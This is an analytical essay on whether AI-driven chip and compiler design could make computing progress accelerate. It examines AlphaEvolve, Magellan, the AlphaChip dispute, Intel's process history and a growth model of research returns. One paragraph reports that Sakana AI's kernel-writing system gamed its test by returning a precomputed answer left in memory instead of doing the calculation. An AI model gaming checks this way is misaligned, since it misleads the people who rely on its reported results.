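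AlphaEvolve saved a larger proportion of the engineers' time. The white paper says this kind of tuning went from several months of work to a few days, while Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says it went from weeks to days.

Another improvement concerns the program that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are still idle, which wastes them. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines that have room for a job:

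score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the fraction of a machine's free processors that the job would use, and m is the fraction of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 free processors and 32 free gigabytes has c and m both equal to 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 8 free processors and 128 free gigabytes has m equal to 0.125 and scores −4.875. The job goes to the first machine, which has the higher score and keeps its free processors and memory in balance. Placing the job on the second machine would leave 112 free gigabytes with only 4 free processors to use them.

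The formula recovers 0.7 percent of Google's computing capacity on average. That is valuable at Google's size, and the saving continues for as long as the company uses the formula. But like the bond in Yudkowsky's story, it provides a one-time increase without changing the growth rate. If computing performance doubles every two years, 0.7 percent is about a week's progress.

AlphaEvolve also sped up FlashAttention, an important kernel, by 32 percent by editing code that a compiler had already optimised. Its first contribution to a chip was much smaller, removing some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. The designers accepted the change, but synthesis software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving, so the finished chip probably gained little.

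A year later, Google DeepMind's update, also called *AlphaEvolve* (2026), described the system as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. It quoted Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, calling one of the system's circuits "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the chip. The update did not give the saving in area, power or time, so outsiders cannot tell whether this circuit matters more than the earlier one. It also reported that AlphaEvolve took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a job that had taken people months. Substrate, a chip-manufacturing company, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography software several times faster, extending the method to the mask calculations at the other end of the loop.

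### A compiler's rules in 143 lines

Compilers have to decide when to copy a function into the place that calls it, a step called inlining. Finding the best set of choices for a whole program is NP-hard, and LLVM's hand-written inlining rules run to 2,115 lines. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to write new ones. A language model writes the logic but leaves the numerical thresholds open, and a separate program tries different values for them. Magellan then builds the compiler with the new rules, compiles a large program and measures the result.

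The first goal was smaller programs. Magellan started from a rule that never inlined anything and took a day and a half to produce programs 5.23 percent smaller than those from LLVM's standard rules. With the separate search for thresholds, the reduction passed 5 percent in about five hours. The new rules take up 143 lines, but they serve only one purpose, while LLVM's rules serve several. Part of their advantage comes from inlining functions that a program calls only once, since the compiler can then delete the original.

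Magellan's rules made more than ten other Google programs 8.79 percent smaller on average, which is probably the source of the "nearly 9 percent" in Google's 2026 update. But Google already had a neural network for the same decisions, about two years old, that saved 8.52 percent. Replacing the network with Magellan's rules makes the programs only about 0.3 percent smaller. The rules' main advantage over the network is that people can read and maintain them like any other code.

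Speed was harder to improve. Magellan tried to make Clang itself run faster, starting from a version that already used profiles and link-time optimisation.

| Starting rules | Language model | Speed of Clang compared with LLVM's standard rules |
|---|---|---|
| Never inline | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.4 percent slower after 60 rounds |
| Never inline | Gemini 3 Pro | No faster after 100 rounds, or about a week |
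| Best rules from Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.61 percent faster |

In the last run, the newer model succeeded only when it started from the older model's work, which is a small example of one round of improvement helping the next. The loop is also unusually direct, because Magellan has to run Clang for every test. But even if a week-long search spent all its time running Clang, making Clang 0.61 percent faster would save only about an hour.

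Magellan's best rule for register allocation gave every value the same priority. The resulting program was 0.15 percent slower than the one compiled with LLVM's elaborate hand-written rules. Much of the human effort behind those rules had therefore gone into decisions that hardly mattered for this program, and AI had little room to make it faster.

AI can also write a whole compiler. In early 2026, Anthropic had 16 copies of its Claude model write a C compiler from scratch for about $20,000. The compiler has about 100,000 lines and can compile Linux. But even with its optimisations on, the programs it compiled ran slower than those compiled by GCC with optimisation off. Since optimisation makes typical programs about three times faster, chip design software built with Claude's compiler would run several times slower than it does now. The experiment showed that AI could cheaply reproduce a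 known kind of tool, but it did not strengthen the self-improvement loop. The compiler could not even compile itself, because it compiles C and is written in Rust.

### Faster kernels, and some that did no work

Companies now use several kinds of AI chip, and each needs its own kernels. Meta built KernelEvolve to write them. In one case it combined a matrix multiplication with the next step, so the intermediate results could stay in fast memory. An expert might well think of this, but would need a lot of trial and error to find block sizes that work. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speed-ups of 1.5 to 2 times on Meta's production workloads, and a development time of hours instead of weeks.

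Large speed-ups need careful checking. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an AI system that had made some kernels 10 to 100 times faster. Within days, outside programmers found that some of the kernels skipped the calculation. Sakana's test program first computed the correct answer with ordinary code and left it in the processor's memory. A kernel that returned the contents of that memory passed the test in almost no time. Another supposedly very fast kernel was slower than the code it replaced. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a flaw in the test.

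Google's engineers avoided most of this risk by limiting what the AI could change. In the Gemini kernel, AlphaEvolve could alter the block sizes but not the arithmetic. The data-centre formula only ranks machines that another program has already found suitable, and LLVM checks that each inlining decision is legal before Magellan's rules apply. FlashAttention was riskier, because AlphaEvolve edited the code itself. Tests on random inputs filtered out wrong versions, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every input. Limiting what the AI can change makes errors less likely, but it rules out many of the larger changes a programmer might make.

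SAT solvers are easier to check because competitions already require proofs. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, used AI agents to rewrite solvers from the 2024 SAT competition. On the 2025 problems, the rewritten solvers outperformed that year's human-written winners. Better solvers could help engineers check circuits sooner, but one that wins a general competition may still be slow inside a circuit checker, as CryptoMiniSat was.

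### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google began using AI to lay out chips several years before AlphaEvolve. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, Nature, 2021) described the method, later named AlphaChip. AlphaChip handles floorplanning, especially placing macros, which are large blocks such as memories. A neural network places one macro at a time on a grid, and a conventional program then places groups of gates around them. The network receives a score based mainly on estimated wire length and congestion. By training on many chip blocks, it learns to choose positions that score better.

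The researchers reported that the network took under six hours to produce floorplans as good as or better than those that took human experts months. On one TPU block, the total time by which signals missed the clock's limit fell from 47.6 nanoseconds in the engineers' layout to 23.3 in the network's, with almost no change in area. Google used the method for a TPU that it then manufactured.

Andrew Kahng, the layout researcher, wrote a favourable commentary for Nature, and his group then tried to reproduce the results. Google had published part of its code, and Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the missing parts for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*. They tested Google's method on public chip designs, because Google's TPU blocks are secret. Simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, generally did better than Google's method, and so did a commercial program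 from Cadence. They also found that Google's code used gate positions from a commercial design tool as a starting point. Without that information, its layouts had longer wires.

Igor Markov, a chip design researcher who worked at Synopsys, went further in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He relied on the tests by Kahng's group and on an unpublished comparison by other Google researchers. He argued that the method was slower than existing software and gave worse layouts, and that the Nature paper had left out data and details that readers needed to check its claims.

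Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed*, objecting mainly that Kahng's group had not trained the network on other blocks before the test, though the method was designed to learn from experience. They added that the group had used a twentieth as many programs to generate training examples and half as many graphics processors, and had stopped some training runs too early. They also said that removing the starting positions had not harmed the results in their own tests.

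The objection about practice is strong, since a network that has never been trained on another chip starts without anything learned from earlier designs. But when Kahng's group ran its tests, Google had not yet released a trained network. Nature looked into the complaints and kept the paper, while Kahng's commentary was withdrawn. In September 2024, Nature published an addendum, and Google released a trained network and said it had used AlphaChip in three generations of TPUs.

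Production use proves that the layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not that they were better than what the best commercial program would have produced for the same blocks. Outsiders cannot settle that question, because they cannot run both programs on Google's own designs with each side's preferred settings. Later tests on public circuits have not helped Google's case much. The 2025 benchmark of six AI-based placement programs found the final chips unsatisfactory.

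### Agents that run the design tools

EDA companies have mostly used AI to operate their existing programs. A layout program has many settings, and engineers used to find good combinations by running it repeatedly. Synopsys introduced DSO.ai in 2020 to automate this search, and Cadence followed with Cerebrus in 2021. Language models can also read a specification, write the circuit description and look for the cause of a failed test. NVIDIA's ChipNeMo, from 2023, answered engineers' questions, wrote scripts and summarised bug reports. Mark Ren, who led ChipNeMo, has since founded Agentrys to build agents that run the design tools themselves and decide what to try next.

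The larger companies moved the same way in 2026. Siemens released a toolkit in February that lets general programming agents run its verification tools. On 30 September, OpenAI and Synopsys announced that they would develop GPT-Synopsys, a model trained to operate Synopsys software and revise a design for speed, power and area. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an overview for investors on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes these plans. It claims that AI is shortening chip design from 18–24 months to less than a year, but its main example is a single chip from OpenAI.

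According to the overview, progress may also be slower here than with kernels because a circuit that looks better after synthesis may turn out worse after placement and routing, and engineers may wait days to find out. At two days per test, 15 successive improvements, as AlphaEvolve needed for matrix multiplication, would take a month even if every attempt succeeded. Running more tests at once would find better candidates at each step but would not reduce the number of steps.

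Customers are also cautious. A large chip company typically gives a new agent to fewer than ten engineers and watches the results for 12 to 18 months before deciding whether to expand its use. By then the agent's language model may be several versions out of date. Even so, ChipAgents, a start-up that sells such agents, reported in July 2026 that more than 120 semiconductor companies were using its product.

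### OpenAI's Jalapeño and the start-ups

OpenAI used its own models when it designed its first chip, Jalapeño, with Broadcom. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), the models explored possible designs, shortened the cycle of changing and checking them, and improved the arithmetic circuits. The project went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. In its June announcement, OpenAI said this was probably the fastest such development ever for an advanced chip.

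It is unclear how much of the speed came from AI, because OpenAI has not estimated how long the project would have taken without it. Broadcom's experienced engineers were also involved, and standard EDA software did the final checks. The nine months exclude the early stages. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), chip analysts who tested Jalapeño in OpenAI's laboratory, put the time from hiring the first team members to tape-out at about 16 months, which they still considered extremely fast.

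OpenAI reports that at full load the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's systems. After the chips arrived, OpenAI's models also rewrote some of the kernels and made selected parts 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the versions human experts had written. OpenAI notes that these speed-ups do not apply to a whole language model. If the selected parts took half of the running time, a 1.8-fold speed-up in them would make the whole model only 1.29 times as fast.

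Jalapeño runs finished models and is not designed to train new ones, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia for training (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). It can still contribute to self-improvement by running the AI agents that design later chips, but this has hardly begun. In August 2026 the second generation was already "deep in development", while OpenAI did not plan to start using the first in its data centres until the end of the year. The second chip's designers have therefore worked almost entirely on other companies' hardware, and any help from Jalapeño would mainly reach the third generation.

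Start-ups make bolder claims. Architect Labs announced in August 2026 that its AI had designed and verified an AI chip called Redwood in under two weeks, from a specification by two human architects. Redwood was running on an FPGA at the time, so the two weeks did not include turning the design into a manufactured chip.

In November, a start-up reported that AI agents had designed Frostbite, a processor with a new architecture. *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026) gives its performance per watt as 4.59 times that of an in-order core, a simple processor that executes instructions in the order they appear. The advantage falls to 3.83 times on the 15 test programs that AI had not tuned. Both figures come from tests before manufacture. The fastest processors do not execute instructions strictly in order, so Frostbite's lead over an in-order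 core is weak evidence of how it compares with them. If Frostbite works as described, it is a larger change than anything AlphaEvolve did to a TPU, because people usually choose the architecture and use tools to refine it.

### Ricursive's first product is a language model

Investors valued Ricursive Intelligence, Goldie and Mirhoseini's company, at $4 billion in January 2026, but it has not yet reported results for a chip. Its first major release is a language model, described in *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model*. A private version of the model runs the company's chip design platform.

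Ricursive designed Ripple to train efficiently on Nvidia's chips, so for now it has adapted the model to the hardware. Hardware that Ripple helped to design, which would complete the loop, is still to come. The company spent $32 million developing and training the model, and says that its training method needs as little as one-sixteenth of the computing that an earlier open method needed to reach the same performance on code. Part of that advantage comes from training on more code, so it would probably be smaller for other kinds of text. Still, a 16-fold gain is far more than anyone has achieved by tuning a single kernel, and Ricursive wrote no custom kernels to get it.

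### Do the gains shrink every year?

When AlphaChip's Nature paper appeared, one online commentator predicted that AI floorplanning would increase the computing available per dollar for training AI by about 10 percent in the first year, 5 percent in the second and 2.5 percent in the third, as the easy improvements ran out. Chalmers uses the same series as an example of a failed explosion. If the gains kept halving, the total would level off at about 21 percent. Researchers can now partly test this forecast. An engineer who had worked on chip layout replied that he doubted performance would improve by even 1 percent, and that he expected a bigger benefit from giving engineers faster feedback.

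No company has published the effect of floorplanning on computing per dollar. The nearest figures are Google's own comparisons of AlphaChip's layouts with those of its engineers:

| TPU generation | Blocks AlphaChip placed | Reduction in wire length |
|---|---|---|
| v5e | 10 | 3.2 percent |
| v5p | 15 | 4.5 percent |
| Trillium | 25 | 6.2 percent |

AlphaChip's advantage over people grew from one generation to the next, but each figure compares it with people, so the later ones include the earlier gains. If the engineers' layouts stayed equally good, AlphaChip began with a 3.2 percent gain, then improved on its own previous results by about 1.3 percent and 1.8 percent. The first gain was the largest, as the forecast implied, but the gains did not keep halving. They were also much smaller than 10 percent, and a given reduction in wire length usually improves the chip's performance by less.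 The engineer's guess of less than 1 percent may be the closest.

Gains shrink faster when an AI system keeps working on one piece of code. *CAKE* (2026) describes agents that rewrite kernels for Nvidia's B200 processor. On a kernel for small matrix multiplications, the first round made the code 1.274 times as fast on average over four table sizes. A second round, aimed at the one size that had become slower, raised this to 1.334, a further gain of less than 5 percent. Magellan's search for a faster Clang also stalled, and it made progress again only with a newer language model.

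Whether the gains shrink over the years therefore depends on how often there is something new to improve. Better language models can find changes that earlier ones missed. New chips also need new kernels, and the first versions usually leave much room for improvement, as the 1.5-fold gains on Jalapeño suggest. If AI makes the kernels for every new chip 50 percent faster within weeks, users get the full benefit of each chip sooner than when engineers needed a year. But the next chip starts with untuned kernels, so AI has to make the same 50 percent gain again. Performance would then be higher in every generation, but it wouldn't grow any faster from one generation to the next.

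## Faster tools and the pace of chip-making

AI can tune the kernels for a new chip within weeks, but the next chip still arrives on its manufacturer's schedule. Intel provides the best evidence of whether more computing power shortens that schedule. It designs processors, makes most of them in its own factories, and uses them in the servers it designs the next ones on. It has published figures about those servers since 2009.

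### What grew 631-fold

In 2009 Intel used about 64,000 servers, four-fifths of its total, for chip design, according to *Intel HPC environment for Silicon Design and Key Learnings* (Krishnapura, Nallapa and colleagues, 2009). For each chip, engineers ran more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week for several quarters. Each complex layer then needed 16,000 to 23,000 jobs for mask correction, which distorts a mask so that it prints the right shape.

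*IT@Intel Data Center Strategy* (Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues, 2025) reports that by August 2025 Intel as a whole had more than 464,000 servers and its design engineers were running over 308 million jobs a week. The 2025 figures are not directly comparable with those for 2009 because they cover all departments' servers and every kind of design job on every chip.

Intel's best-known figure is a 631-fold increase in its high-performance computing environment. The chart behind it covers only capacity for tape-out, the calculations that turn a finished layout into masks, from about 2005 to 2024. That capacity doubled about every two years. The number of computing problems that affected tape-out fell from 3.22 to 0.01 per thousand masks.

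Design computing as a whole grew much more slowly. These are the increases from 2010 to 2024:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Capacity for design work | 35-fold |
| Processor cores | 19-fold |
| Servers | 9-fold |
| Spending on design data centres | 1.3-fold |

Capacity per core therefore rose only about 1.9-fold in 14 years, or 4 to 5 percent a year. Most of the growth in total capacity came from adding many more cores, which Intel could afford because the cost per unit of capacity fell by 96 percent. Part of that saving came from the improvement loop, through better chips, and part came from management, such as replacing only the processor and memory in old servers, which saves at least 44 percent of the cost of a full replacement.

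Intel's *Increasing EDA Performance and Throughput* shows the same pattern over a shorter time. A newer 64-core server did up to 2.4 times as much design work as a 32-core server from two generations earlier, or at most 1.2 times as much per core. Extra cores help with mask correction and random testing, which consist of thousands of separate jobs, but much less with a single long simulation.

In 2006, Intel took 11 minutes and 41 seconds to complete a mask-correction test on 30 servers. By early 2009, six servers with newer processors took 10 minutes and 25 seconds and used about a quarter of the power. Krishnapura and colleagues presented this mainly as a way to do the work with fewer machines. Intel could have kept 30 machines and finished much sooner, but it also had more complex masks to calculate.

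### Intel's process generations

A process generation is a set of manufacturing methods that makes smaller or better transistors than the last. The names used to refer roughly to the size of a feature in nanometres, but they have long been little more than labels. These are the approximate dates when Intel's main generations reached the market in volume:

| Process | Date | Time since the previous row |
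|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | Late 2007 | |
| 32 nm | Early 2010 | About 2 years |
| 22 nm | Spring 2012 | About 2 years |
| 14 nm | Late 2014 | 2.5 years |
| 10 nm | 2019 | Almost 5 years |
| Intel 4 | End of 2023 | Over 4 years |
| 18A | End of 2025 | 2 years |

More computing was not enough to speed up Intel's schedule for new chip generations. The Next Platform's *Intel’s Own Supercomputer Powers Moore’s Law Life Support* reported that the company's computing for process research had increased 50-fold between 2005 and late 2015. By then, the usual two years between generations had become two and a half.

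The 14 nm process was the first to slip badly. *Intel's 10nm Cannonlake Chips Won't Arrive Until Second Half Of 2017*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Intel had promised production for late 2013, but the chips only just appeared in late 2014. The 10 nm process slipped much further. AnandTech reported that Intel had planned volume production for late 2016 and then moved it to the second half of 2017. In April 2018, Intel postponed it again to 2019 (Shilov (2018), *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*).

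In 2015, Intel's then chief executive, Brian Krzanich, blamed lithography, the printing of patterns with light. He said it was getting harder and needed more and more "multipattern" steps (MacTech (2015)). Intel was still using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, which cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure, so engineers split a layer's pattern among several masks and printed them one after another. Each extra exposure has to line up with the others and requires more coating and etching, which takes time and creates more chances for a defect.

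Small losses at each step add up over a long process. If every step leaves 99.9 percent of the chips undamaged, 61 percent still work after 500 steps and only 37 percent after 1,000. Intel could make 10 nm chips in 2018, but too few of them worked. TOP500 reported that the first model shipped in small numbers with its graphics section switched off.

The design goals made this worse. CDRinfo reported that an Intel executive attributed the poor yields to very aggressive density scaling. Intel wanted to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as at 14 nm, instead of the usual two times. That gain over almost five years equals one doubling about every 3.3 years, so the long gap in the table slightly exaggerates the slowdown, though progress was still much slower than before.

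Intel seems to have repeated part of the mistake with 18A, which introduced a new transistor shape and moved the power wiring to the back of the chip. Its finance chief, David Zinsner, admitted in June 2026 that 18A was delayed partly because Intel took too large a step, according to TechNews' *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026).

Intel's position is better in 2026. It shipped its first 18A processors by the end of 2025, and Intel (2026) reported a server processor on 18A, higher yields and shorter factory cycle times. The next process, 14A, had fewer defects in mid-2026 than 18A had at the same stage (Kovar (2026), in *Intel CEO*). But Shilov (2026), in *Intel commits to 14A mass production in 2028*, reported that Intel does not plan to begin high-volume production of 14A until 2028. That would again be a gap of at least two years, so Intel hopes only to return to roughly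 its old pace.

### No second Intel to compare with

Intel engineers Stettler and Krishnapura (2016) write in *Moore's Law* that the company's supercomputers are part of the improvement loop and that Intel could not keep up with Moore's law without them.

Engineers could once treat a transistor as a flat diagram, for example, and simulate it on a desktop computer within minutes or hours. Newer transistors are three-dimensional and so small that one stray atom can distort the current, so some simulations have to follow individual atoms and use quantum physics. Calculating the current through one such device at ten voltages would take almost 15 years on one processor core, or about a day on 20,000 cores.

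Computing was also essential for the masks. Mark Bohr, a senior process engineer at Intel, said in 2015 that designing masks for the 10 nm process took a million hours of processor time. That is 114 years on a single core, or about 32 hours on the 31,104-core supercomputer Intel was using, if every core were fully occupied.

Yudkowsky asked how much Intel's pace would change if its computers were much faster or slower. Answering that would require a second Intel with the same engineers, factories and physical problems but different computers. Without one, the dates fit several explanations. Computing may have greatly sped up work on each generation while the problems became harder even faster. It may have made little difference to most of the schedule but been essential for a few steps, such as masks. Or some of it may have gone into refinements that Intel could have done without.

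Over these two decades, engineers' own computers did not help them enough to make new process generations arrive faster and faster, even with growing budgets. Either this help was weak or rising difficulty cancelled it out. The dates alone don't show which, because they can look the same whether faster computers barely helped or kept progress from stopping.

Intel's *High-Performance Computing For Silicon Design* reports that tape-out, one step in making a chip, took 25 days for the first 65 nm processor and ten days for the first 45 nm processor, after the company had installed its new computing system. The masks had become more complex in between, so the new system may have had a larger effect than this difference suggests. But the 15 days saved are only 2 percent of a two-year interval between generations, and cutting the remaining ten days to zero would save less than 1.5 percent more.

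Rising demand will also use up part of the future growth in computing. Krishnapura and colleagues expect Intel's need for computing capacity to grow by 30 to 40 percent a year or more, doubling every two to two and a half years.

### TSMC and Nvidia

TSMC, which makes chips designed by other companies, kept advancing when Intel stalled. Engadget (2018) reported that TSMC had released 10 nm chips by April 2018, although Intel's planned 10 nm process was denser and closer to what TSMC called 7 nm. TSMC began volume production at 7 nm in 2018, at 5 nm in 2020, at 3 nm at the end of 2022 and at 2 nm at the end of 2025.

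This makes it hard to blame Intel's long delay on a general limit of physics or computing. TSMC chose smaller steps, and in 2019 it adopted extreme ultraviolet light, which reduced the need for multiple exposures. Intel did not adopt it until Intel 4. These choices probably mattered more than any difference between the two companies' servers. But TSMC, the more successful company, also slowed down, as its gaps grew from two years to about two and a half and then three.

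Nvidia's release dates are the best candidate for evidence of acceleration. The company introduced major data-centre processors in 2017, 2020, 2022 and 2024, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced in 2024 that it would move to yearly releases. It scheduled Blackwell Ultra for 2025 and Rubin for 2026. Nvidia also uses its own processors for chip design and mask calculation, so if the loop were growing stronger, one would expect to see it there.

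However, a company can release a chip every year even if each one takes three years to develop, by having three teams start one year apart. Adding teams increases the number of releases, but it doesn't let any team start with better tools. Nvidia could afford more teams. Its research and development spending rose from $7.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later.

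The releases also differ in how much they change. Blackwell used a refined version of the previous generation's manufacturing process, and much of its gain came from joining two large pieces of silicon and calculating with numbers stored in fewer bits. Blackwell Ultra was an improved version of Blackwell. Nvidia can therefore release new products between TSMC's process generations without those generations arriving any sooner.

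A better test is improvement per year. If a company used to make its chips four times faster every two years and now makes them twice as fast every year, the chips are improving at the same rate, in smaller, more frequent steps. Even if the annual growth rate did double, that would be a single speed-up, not runaway growth.

### The steps that computing barely shortens

Much of the time between having an idea for a better transistor and producing a useful number of chips is spent making and testing physical things. The table gives rough figures for the most advanced processes. Some steps overlap, and costs vary greatly from company to company.

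| Step | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developing a process | Several years | Billions of dollars |
| Making a set of masks | Weeks | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Processing wafers | Three to four months | Roughly $20,000 to $30,000 per wafer |
| Packaging and testing a new chip | Several months to a year or more | Depends on the chip |
| Building and equipping a factory | Three to five years | $20 billion or more |

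Engineers developing a chip-making process use simulations to choose promising materials and transistor shapes, and Bohr said that this let Intel explore far more options than laboratory work alone could. But simulations do not reliably predict which of a thousand steps will leave a particle on the wafer, so engineers have to make wafers and examine them to find out whether a correction works. If each full run takes three months, they can complete only four successive rounds a year, each building on the last. Intel originally planned to produce 10 nm chips in volume in late 2016. Between then and late 2019, there was time for about 12 such rounds. Running more experiments in parallel helps, and engineers can test some steps without completing a wafer.

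Chip designers can start before a process is ready by using a process design kit, which contains the factory's rules and models of its transistors. *Intel's Q3'26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026) reports that the kit for Intel's 14A process reached version 0.9, close to final, in October 2026. Volume production in 2028 would still be more than a year away. In the second quarter of 2026, Intel spent $3.4 billion on research and development for both its processes and its chips.

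After the computers have calculated the patterns, a machine uses electron beams to draw each one on a plate called a mask, which typically takes many hours. Technicians then inspect the mask for defects and repair it. An advanced chip needs dozens of masks. A mask shop can work on several at once if it has enough machines, so buying more machines shortens this step more readily than improving the software does.

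Factories often measure the speed of wafer processing in days per mask layer. At one to one and a half days per layer, a chip with 80 layers takes 80 to 120 days. As a rough check, Intel's accounts show that it held $8.7 billion of unfinished products at the end of June 2026, equal to about 82 days of its cost of sales. The average product probably takes longer than that because an unfinished wafer is valued at only part of its final cost, although the figure also includes chips waiting for packaging or testing.

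Wafers spend much of their time in the factory waiting in queues. Better scheduling software can shorten the queues, but only to a limit, because companies want to keep machines that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars as busy as possible, and busier machines mean longer waits. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, waiting and processing together take five times as long as processing alone when a machine is busy 80 percent of the time, and ten times as long when it is busy 90 percent of the time. Real factories are more regular than this model, but they face the same tradeoff between busy machines and short queues. A company can rush a few urgent wafers past the others, but it can't do this for every wafer.

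**Testing real chips.** The first finished chips go to engineers who check whether they start, run software correctly and stay reliable when hot. These tests find faults that no simulation covered. Nvidia had to change a Blackwell mask in 2024 because too few of the chips worked. Such a correction can take engineers only days to design but still delay the chip by months.

TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. Intel announced two factories in Ohio in 2022, for more than $20 billion, and expected production to begin in 2025. In 2025 it postponed the first one to 2030 or 2031, mainly to match its spending to demand. Intel allows 13 weeks just to install the computers in a factory, and it meets that goal 95 percent of the time by copying a setup that has already worked elsewhere.

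Existing factories can produce more when their yields improve, and Intel attributed some of its higher output in 2026 to better yields and shorter cycle times. For larger increases, it still needs buildings and machines. In the first half of 2026 it spent about $7.6 billion on property, plant and equipment, and it announced a €5 billion investment to expand production on an existing process. Faster design software does not reduce the number of lithography machines these factories have to buy or the time suppliers need to build them.

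## What the past loop implies for AI that designs chips

For half a century, chip engineers have used faster and faster computers, yet the pace of chip improvement has not kept rising. This doesn't show that AI engineers would also fail to raise it, because they would run on the chips they design and so could think faster as the chips improved, which human engineers can't do.

### Engineers who run on their own chips

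Yudkowsky set out this difference in *Sustained Strong Recursion* by asking whether chip progress depends on calendar time or on research time. Chip speed had doubled about every 18 months, which could mean 18 months on the calendar or 18 months of engineers' thinking and experimenting. With human engineers the two are the same, so past measurements cannot show which one matters. Yudkowsky preferred the second reading, because research, not the passing of time, improves chips. If he is right, engineers who are programs would finish the next 18 months of work in nine months when run on chips twice as fast.

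He had guessed that much faster computers would barely shorten the doubling time for human engineers at Intel. But engineers who themselves ran on chips six doublings ahead would do everything 64 times as fast, so the doubling time would fall from 18 months to less than nine days. If the next breakthrough needed ten years of research, they would still experience all ten years, but everyone else would wait about eight weeks.

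In the example, Yudkowsky supposed that not only the engineers but the whole economy, including investors and customers, ran on the chips, and that robots and sensors got faster at the same rate. He did not think any of this was realistic. One commenter objected that faster design would help only to a limited extent, because Intel would still need hugely expensive factories. Yudkowsky had partly allowed for this, writing that if hands and instruments limit the engineers more than thinking does, the pace depends on progress in robots and sensors.

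Tyler answered that engineers had never worked at a constant speed. Their brains had stayed the same, but machines and culture had made them far more capable. He described a person who photographs an IQ test with a phone, sends it to paid solvers in India and hands in a very high score within twenty minutes. Machines had helped engineers for as long as anyone had measured Moore's law, so the measured rate already includes that help. Yudkowsky attributed all the progress to people working at a constant speed, then calculated what would happen if those people sped up. If computers supplied part of the progress, he counted that part twice.

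### Fitting the model to 43 years of Moore's law

The size of Tyler's correction depends on how much of the research computers were doing. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the data needed to estimate the correction's effect. It adds up spending on semiconductor research by 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divides the total by the average income of American men with university degrees to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or about 6.8 percent a year. Over the same period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, which is a continuous growth rate of 35 percent a year.

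The philosopher David Thorstad takes these figures as a warning. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas run out because of the problem itself, no matter who works on it, so AI researchers would face the same decline. The AI researcher Carl Shulman drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that the computing a dollar buys grew about a million-fold over the period of the study, and that if this computing could run programs able to replace engineers, an 18-fold rise in the work would be trivial.

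The growth model allows a comparison of the two readings. In the model, progress stays steady when growing effort exactly cancels growing difficulty. Chips doubled 21.5 times while research effort doubled 4.2 times, so r, the returns to research, is about 5. The inverse, β/λ, is about 0.2.

That calculation ignores the engineers' computers. Suppose instead that computing made up a share a of the research effort and grew in step with chip performance. Each doubling of performance then came with 0.19 doublings of people and one whole doubling of computing:

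β/λ = 0.19 × (1 − a) + a = 0.19 + 0.81a

The more the computers contributed, the more effort each doubling took, and the lower r must be. The table applies the formula to four of Bloom and colleagues' measures of research.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | r, ignoring computers | r if computing's share was 5 percent | r if computing's share was half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count, based on semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 7.2 | 5.5 | 1.8 |
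| Main estimate | 18-fold | 5.2 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| Broad count, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 4.6 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Intel alone, narrow count | 347-fold | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Intel's figure exaggerates how much harder research became. In 1971 Intel was a very young company with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending, and much of its later growth came from taking a larger share of the industry.

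Tyler's correction lowers r substantially, but in this calculation r stays above 1 unless computing's share was already 100 percent. In that case r would be 1, replacing the last engineers would change nothing, and Tyler would be right to expect no break.

The model also explains why the loop did not run away in the past. Growth accelerates when a times r is greater than 1, and the main estimate of this product is 0.21 with a 5 percent share and 0.84 with a half share. If AI did all the research on the chips it designed, the share would be 1, and growth would accelerate in both cases. Steady growth while human engineers did part of the research is therefore weak evidence against runaway growth once AI does all of it.

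Growth could accelerate while people still did some of the research. The acceleration would start once computing's share passed 23 percent if r is 4.3, or 60 percent if r is 1.7.

Spending gives a rough idea of computing's past share, because a company that divides its budget well will spend on computing in proportion to what computing contributes. Shulman said that computer time was not the main cost of designing chips at Nvidia, making them at TSMC or developing lithography machines at ASML. That suggests a share well below half, and so a value of r nearer to 4 than to 2.

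The equation soon gives absurd results if taken literally. Suppose AI replaces all the researchers, the next doubling still takes 24 months, and twice the effort brings twice the progress. With r at 4.3, the second doubling takes 14 months and the fifth takes less than three, less time than a factory needs to process one batch of wafers.

### What could stop the acceleration

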